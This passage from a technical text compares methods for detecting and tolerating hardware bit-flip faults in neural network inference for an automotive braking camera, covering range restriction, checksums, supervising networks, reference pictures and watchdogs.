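Without the limit, a value of 60 would have raised "lamp post" to 31.3 in the clear picture. With the limit, the fault can shift the two scores relative to each other by at most 0.56, so it cannot change the answer if the normal margin is larger. The 2.5 in the last row is a normal activation, so range restriction cannot detect that it is wrong. Range restriction also cannot restore a value that a fault has made too small. Ranger replaces one wrong number with a less harmful one, which is closer to fault tolerance than to correction, although its developers call it a fault corrector.

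Chen and colleagues tested Ranger by flipping single bits in the results of calculations in eight networks. In six classifiers, Ranger reduced the share of flips that changed the answer from 14.9 to 0.4 per cent. In two networks that steer a car, it reduced the share of harmful flips from 25.0 to 0.5 per cent in one and from 20.4 to 7.4 per cent in the other. The second network ends with an arctangent, which can turn a small change in its input into a large change of angle. Ranger increased the amount of arithmetic by 0.5 per cent and the average time per inference on a graphics processor by 2.4 per cent.

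These results are for faults in arithmetic; the team assumed that other mechanisms protected the memory. They left out the last layer and used only ten pictures per network. Each undamaged network handled all ten of its pictures correctly, so pictures with narrow margins, like the unclear one in the table, may be underrepresented.

Tighter limits catch more faults but also cut off some correct values. In a retrained version of the weaker steering network, the team set the limit so that 99.9 per cent of recorded values fell below it. Harmful faults fell from 22.5 per cent without protection to 2.9 per cent. The average steering error without faults rose from 2.65 to 2.88 degrees, a loss of accuracy the team describes as marginal, but the root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large mistakes, rose by 41 per cent.

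An 8-bit network already has a form of range restriction. Its designers normally choose the scale so that the 8-bit range just covers the usual activations, and the chip cuts off anything larger. Adding Ranger to such a network would probably help less than in these tests, which used 32-bit and 16-bit numbers. A floating-point network also needs a separate check for NaN, since a simple comparison with a limit may let it through.

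### Activation functions with built-in limits

Designers can also replace the rectifier with a function that never exceeds 1, such as the sigmoid or the hard sigmoid. The sigmoid is a smooth S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The hard sigmoid approximates it with straight lines and equals 0 below −3, 1 above 3, and x/6 + 0.5 in between. *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection* compares both with the rectifier in a network that labels every pixel of a road scene. The last two columns of the table give results for the pruned 8-bit networks on an embedded board.

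| Function | Pixels changed per flip, 32-bit (%) | Pixels changed per flip, pruned and quantised (%) | Weighted IoU (%) | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectifier | 4.21 | 0.76 | 88.4 | 22.7 |
| Sigmoid | 2.55 | 0.14 | 81.0 | 0.6 |
| Hard sigmoid | 2.30 | 0.24 | 80.7 | 19.8 |

The sigmoid is slow because the board's accelerator cannot compute it, so it runs on a general-purpose core instead. The sigmoid network drew the least power but used the most energy because it took so long to process each frame (Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe, 2024, *Designing DNNs for a trade-off between robustness and processing performance*). The hard sigmoid avoids this problem, but its weighted IoU is almost 8 points lower than the rectifier's.

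The hard-sigmoid network's threefold advantage per bit flip may not mean fewer errors per hour. After pruning, it had 1.47 million parameters and the rectifier network had 0.32 million, so at the same upset rate per bit, the hard-sigmoid network would receive 4.6 times as many flips. If the averages in the table hold for a randomly chosen bit, the extra flips more than cancel the advantage.

The limits do not protect the last layer either. In the 32-bit networks, a flip in the top exponent bit of one of the final biases changed 34 per cent of pixels with the rectifier, 53 per cent with the hard sigmoid and 70 per cent with the sigmoid. The difference comes largely from the signs of the biases. A huge positive bias assigns the whole picture to one class, and five of the sigmoid network's six biases happened to be positive, compared with three of the rectifier network's. Because there are only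 six final biases, storing each of them three times would take almost no extra memory.

### Checksums for matrix multiplication

Most of a network's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which the computer can check by calculating the sum of the results in two ways. It can add up the finished results, or it can add up the weights first and multiply the inputs by those sums. If the two totals differ, an error occurred in the calculation.

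In the earlier example of an accelerator grid, one unit had the weights 4 and 1 and the other had −1 and 5. Their first weights add up to 3 and their second weights to 6. The table shows the check for two inputs, (3, 2) and (1, 4), whose first numbers add up to 4 and second numbers to 6.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum of results | Sum calculated separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (3, 2) | 14 | 7 | 21 | 3 × 3 + 2 × 6 = 21 |
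| Input (1, 4) | 8 | 19 | 27 | 1 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 27 |
| Sum of results | 22 | 26 | | |
| Sum calculated separately | 4 × 4 + 6 × 1 = 22 | 4 × (−1) + 6 × 5 = 26 | | |

Suppose a flipped bit turns the 14 into 46. The first row now adds up to 53 instead of 21, and the first column to 54 instead of 22. Only one result lies in both, and both sums are too high by 32, so the computer can subtract 32 and get 14 back.

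A version that needs less computation checks only the rows. It shows that the first row is wrong but not which result in it, so the computer has to repeat the calculation. *V-ABFT* (2026) describes a second row sum that multiplies each result by its position. In the example, this sum should be 14 + 2 × 7 = 28 but comes out as 60, an error of 32. Dividing this by the error in the first sum, also 32, gives 1, so the wrong result is in unit 1. An error of 32 in unit 2 would have changed the second sum by 64, and 64/32 = 2. For a layer with 256 units, one row check adds 0.4 per cent to the number of multiplications, plus the additions for summing the results.

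A simple row check can miss two errors in the same row if they cancel out, for instance if one result is 32 too high and the other 32 too low. It also misses a wrong input, because both calculations use it.

Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso (2026), in *ESupNNet*, point out that such checksums protect the operation but do not necessarily reveal errors in the parameters. For stored weights, detection depends on when the computer adds them up. Suppose the weight 4 has become 12 in memory. If the computer adds up the weights afterwards, it gets 11 instead of 3, both calculations contain the same error, and the check passes. If it uses the sum of 3 stored when the model was built, the first row gives 45 instead of 21 and the check fails. Designers can therefore catch many damaged weights by calculating the sums in advance and storing them safely.

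Floating-point numbers cause another problem because the computer rounds after every step. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. From left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101. The totals differ by 1 without any fault. *V-ABFT* describes the resulting trade-off, in which the threshold has to be large enough to ignore rounding but small enough to detect real errors. With a threshold of 2, the check would miss a real error of 1.5.

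Integer sums are exact as long as they fit into the accumulator, so an 8-bit network with 32-bit accumulators does not have this problem. But an exact check also raises alarms for errors that the network would have masked. *ReaLM* (2025), a paper on language models, criticises classical checksums for ignoring this resilience and proposes a detection rule based on measured tolerance to avoid needless recomputation. For the braking camera, an occasional unnecessary recomputation would add a few milliseconds, and a strict rule does not need adjusting after retraining.

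### Selective hardening

Running a whole network three times and taking a majority vote adds 200 per cent to the computation. If one sensitive layer accounts for 5 per cent of the computation, tripling only that layer adds 10 per cent. *Special Session* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2022), a survey of fault-tolerant designs, describes several variants of this idea. One places important units on a better-protected part of the chip. Another adds a small processor that redoes the work of permanently broken cells anywhere in the grid.

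Designers first have to find the sensitive layers by fault injection, and their positions differ between networks. Debnath, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *RAPID-DNN*, corrupted one layer at a time in five image classifiers and averaged the loss of accuracy over several kinds of fault. The most sensitive layer in ResNet-18 was the first, with an average loss of 39 percentage points. In VGG-16 it was the last, with a loss of 18 points, so a rule such as "protect the first layer" would have missed it.

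Their method uses the sensitivities to decide which of two simulated accelerators should run each layer, without duplicating anything. It weighs accuracy under faults against speed and energy. Compared with a method that considers only speed and energy, it raised average accuracy from 47.5 to 57.3 per cent when one value in ten had a random flipped bit. The total running time of the five networks increased by 2.4 per cent and their energy use by 3.3 per cent. These totals mostly reflect the largest network. For the small SqueezeNet, running time rose by 14.8 per cent.

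The source of the improvement is unclear. The paper describes the same fault model and number format for both accelerators, and an injection procedure that does not depend on which one runs the layer, so moving a layer should not change how often its values are wrong. The fault rates are also very high. When one value in 100 was wrong, the gain was only 0.5 to 1.3 points, and even that rate is far above what background radiation would cause. Sensitivity measurements like these are useful for deciding what to triplicate, but using them to choose an accelerator needs to be tested on real chips whose fault rates differ.

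### Training with injected faults

A network can also be trained to depend less on any single value. In fault-aware training, the training program flips bits or changes activations at random, measures the damaged network's mistakes, and adjusts the weights to reduce them. Liu and colleagues describe training that penalises large weights, since an error in a large weight usually has more effect. If a chip has known broken cells, its maker can retrain the network to work around them.

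This method adds no overhead to each inference, which makes it attractive for small devices. Cano-Páez and colleagues note that training takes more energy, that accuracy without faults can fall, and that a maker cannot use the method on a model it has already trained and validated. A carmaker would also have to repeat much of the fault testing for the retrained network.

The network learns to tolerate only the faults used in training. If these are single random bit flips, there is little reason to expect it to tolerate a block error that corrupts 2,048 addresses, or magnetic pulses that always hit the same part of memory. The carmaker could train with recorded error patterns, but it would need different patterns for the final test. Otherwise the test would show only that the network had learned the patterns used in training.

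### Networks that supervise other networks

ESupNNet adds a second, much smaller network that receives the main network's class scores and estimates whether the answer is wrong because of a fault. Inputs of the same class tend to produce similar patterns of scores, so an unusual pattern can reveal a fault. In the paper's example, a flipped bit made a digit classifier read a 5 as a 7. For real sevens, the class "6" normally has the lowest score, but here it had one of the highest. The second network learns many such patterns from examples with and without flipped bits.

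Cano-Páez and colleagues tested a supervising network on five image classifiers. It increased the number of parameters by 0.3 to 1.1 per cent. It detected 91 to 95 per cent of the wrong answers caused by a single flipped bit, but also raised false alarms for 2.6 to 12 per cent of correct answers.

At 30 frames a second, a false-alarm rate of 2.6 per cent would mean 46 alarms a minute, and 12 per cent would mean 216. The rate in a healthy network may be lower, because half of the correct answers in the test came from networks with a flipped bit that had done no harm. But the test left out pictures that the undamaged network gets wrong, about 19 per cent for ResNet-50, and these could cause further alarms. A designer could make the system respond only after several alarms in a row. This works for a damaged weight, which affects every frame, but would miss an error that lasts only one frame.

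In *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026), counters in the accelerator record statistics for each layer of the network, such as the share of activations close to zero, and a small detector compares them with stored normal values. If the detector raises an alarm, the system looks for the layers that deviate most and resets their suspicious weights to the layer's average. This requires storing only two numbers per layer and no copy of the weights.

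The detector was right in 91.3 per cent of tests with one random flip and 97.4 per cent with eight. By bit position, it was right in 95 to 98 per cent of tests for exponent bits, 90 to 93 per cent for the sign bit, and only 70 to 75 per cent for fraction bits. A 32-bit number has 23 fraction bits, so if every bit were equally likely to flip, the result for a single flip should be about 79 per cent. The paper does not explain why it reports 91.3 per cent instead. Flips in fraction bits usually do little harm, so missing them matters less.

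The repair worked well when the flips had produced extreme values. After 15 flips, ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 69.8 to 0.1 per cent, and the repair raised it to 67.4 per cent. The repair did much worse after 100 flips in the sign bits of large weights. Another ResNet-18 fell from 93.1 to 29.3 per cent and recovered only to 46.9. Rahaman and colleagues write that the filter is designed to catch exactly these weights, but the recovery was probably weak because the filter cannot distinguish a damaged large weight from a healthy one when the layer's average is close to zero. A weight of −0.4 is then about as far from the average as the correct 0.4.

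The coverage and overhead figures also come from different detectors. Coverage is reported for three larger classifiers running together in software, and overhead for a tiny network with layers of 16, 8 and 4 units, designed for the chip. The tiny network needs less than 3 per cent more energy and less than 4 per cent more chip area, and inference takes 6 to 10 per cent longer. One of the statistics that contributed most to detection was the "loss", which normally measures the distance from the correct answer, and a car on the road does not have that answer. Before relying on these results, a carmaker would need the coverage tests repeated on the small detector with data available in operation.

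### Checks around the model

Designers can also check the model without analysing how it works. The simplest check for stored weights is a checksum, which a program recalculates while the car is driving. If the braking camera's network has 25 megabytes of weights and the program checks 1 megabyte per frame, a full check takes 25 frames, or 0.83 seconds. In the earlier example, the camera could miss a pedestrian at 40 metres for 44 frames without a collision. That leaves 19 frames, or about 0.6 seconds, to reload the weights and resume detection.

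A checksum of the weights does not cover instructions, scales or addresses unless the program includes them, and on some chips the program cannot read them. A **known reference input** can help in that case. The computer regularly runs a stored picture through the network and compares the scores with stored correct ones. One reference picture per second takes up a thirtieth of the camera's inferences. This tests the whole path from memory to output but not the camera, which still needs other checks, such as light-shielded pixels or a second sensor.

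Checking a single reference picture can miss a fault, especially if the program compares only the top class. In the Neural Compute Stick experiments by Kučerák and colleagues, the milder collapses left about 23 per cent of answers unchanged, so a check with one picture would miss such a collapse about 23 per cent of the time. A check with three independent pictures would miss it about 1 per cent of the time. Comparing all the scores would catch more faults, since damage often changes the scores without changing the top class.

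A **watchdog** is a timer that the program has to reset regularly. If the program hangs, the timer runs out and restarts the computer. A watchdog alone does not detect wrong answers, but designers can make it stricter by letting the program reset the timer only after the model gives the correct result for a reference picture.

Running the model twice on the same picture and comparing the results reveals a brief arithmetic error, because the error is unlikely to recur in the same way. It does not reveal a damaged weight, because both runs use the same wrong weight and get the same wrong score. It also does not reveal a permanently stuck multiplier if both runs use it in the same way. When a check raises an alarm, Cano-Páez and colleagues therefore advise reloading the parameters before repeating the inference.

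Diverse inference avoids some of these shared errors. Liu and colleagues describe a design in which several small, different networks run in parallel and vote, using fewer resources than three copies of one large network. Each network has its own weights, so a bit flip in one weight affects only one vote. A corrupted input image still affects all of them.

The right response depends on how long the error lasts:

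| Outcome | Check that reveals it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong result | Matrix checksum or second run | Repeat the inference |
| Wrong results until reload | Weight checksum or reference picture | Reload, test, then repeat |
| Hang | Watchdog | Restart and reload |
| Error returns after reloading | The same check fails again | Go to a safe state |

Reloading needs an undamaged copy in permanent storage, so the computer should check that copy's checksum first. If the error returns after reloading, the likely cause is a permanent hardware fault, and reloading again wastes time. In a car with a driver, the safe state may be to switch off automatic braking and display a warning. A driverless car has to use whatever sensors and computers still work to slow down and stop. The software for this should be simple and run on separate hardware, because it has to work when the main computer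 fails.

### Comparing coverage and cost

In the table, the entries for checksums and reference pictures use the examples above, and the watchdog's time limit is only an illustration.

| Protection | Faults covered | Delay | Extra memory | Extra computation or energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range restriction (Ranger) | Activations outside the normal range | None | Two limits per layer | 0.5% more arithmetic |
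| Matrix checksum, rows only | Wrong sums, and damaged weights if the stored sums are intact | End of the layer | 0.4% more weights | About 0.4% more multiplications |
| Supervising network (ESupNNet) | Wrong classes caused by flipped weights | End of the inference | 0.3–1.1% more parameters | Not reported |
| Activation monitor (BARE-AI) | Unusual activation statistics | Inference takes 6–10% longer | A few kilobytes | Less than 3% more energy |
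| Weight checksum | Changed weights | Up to 0.8 seconds | A few bytes per block | Reading 1 MB more per frame |
| Reference picture | Lasting errors from memory to output | Up to 1 second | One picture and its scores | 3% more inferences |
| Second run | Brief errors in the arithmetic | One more inference | One set of scores | 100% more inferences |
| Watchdog | Hangs | 0.1 seconds | Almost none | Almost none |

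Matrix checksums, weight checksums, a few reference pictures and a watchdog would be a reasonable starting point for the braking camera. Together they cover brief errors, lasting errors and hangs, with an overhead of a few per cent. They need only new stored values after retraining, because none of them depends on what a normal pattern of scores looks like. A supervising network could catch some of the errors that get past these checks, if its makers can reduce the false alarms.

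### Many flips, and disturbances that reach the checker

Coverage measured with single bit flips may not hold when many bits change at once. Chen and colleagues also tested Ranger with two to five flips in different values. On average, 0.9 per cent of these faults still changed a classifier's answer, compared with 47.6 per cent without protection. In the steering networks, 7 per cent did harm. These are good results for a few arithmetic errors, but they do not show what happens when interference damages a large part of the weights.

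Corrective methods can fail abruptly as more bits flip. Cano-Páez and colleagues compare their design with Stegano-ECC, a 2026 method that stores check bits in the least important bits of the weights. With Stegano-ECC, ResNet-50 lost no accuracy when one bit in a million flipped, but lost 45 percentage points when one in 10,000 did. Each group of check bits could repair only one error, and at the higher rate many groups probably contained more than one.

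Detection often gets easier as damage increases. BARE-AI detected 1,000 random flips in about 93 per cent of tests, and a checksum of the weights would almost certainly reveal such damage. At one flip in a million bits, ESupNNet's accuracy was 18 points higher than normal with ResNet-50 but 16 points lower with EfficientNetV2. The rise may only mean that almost every answer had become wrong, so an alarm would nearly always be correct.

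The pulses in the memory-chip experiment by Breier and colleagues changed about two million bits, far more than any of these tests did. No repair based on averages or a few check bits could restore that many weights. After widespread damage, the computer should reload the whole model instead of trying to repair it.

A disturbance can also affect the protection itself. Rahaman and colleagues argue that their monitor is safe from attacks that flip bits in the weights, because it stores its data in a different type of memory on the chip. Their argument is convincing for Rowhammer, an attack that repeatedly reads rows of main memory until neighbouring bits flip. It does not cover radiation, which can flip bits in both types of memory, or a dip in a shared power supply. The monitor's small size helps against random particle strikes. If it takes up 4 kilobytes and the weights 12 megabytes, only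 about one flip in 3,000 hits the monitor. Its size helps much less against interference that affects the whole chip.

If a check detects 98 per cent of lasting errors when it works, but one disturbance in ten also disables it for the rest of the drive, its coverage falls to 0.9 × 98, or about 88 per cent. A check that recovers after a moment loses much less coverage, because a damaged weight will still be there at the next check. Designers should therefore give the checker its own power supply and clock where possible, and require it to keep sending a changing "healthy" signal. If the signal stops, the car goes to its safe state.

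The checker's stored values need protection too. If a flipped bit changes one of Ranger's upper limits from 10 to 0, Ranger will set every positive activation in that layer to zero, in every frame. Rahaman and colleagues suggest error-correcting codes for their monitor's data, three copies of its detector with a majority vote, and regular comparison with a checksum stored in permanent fuses on the chip. These measures would add a lot of overhead for millions of weights but very little for a few kilobytes.
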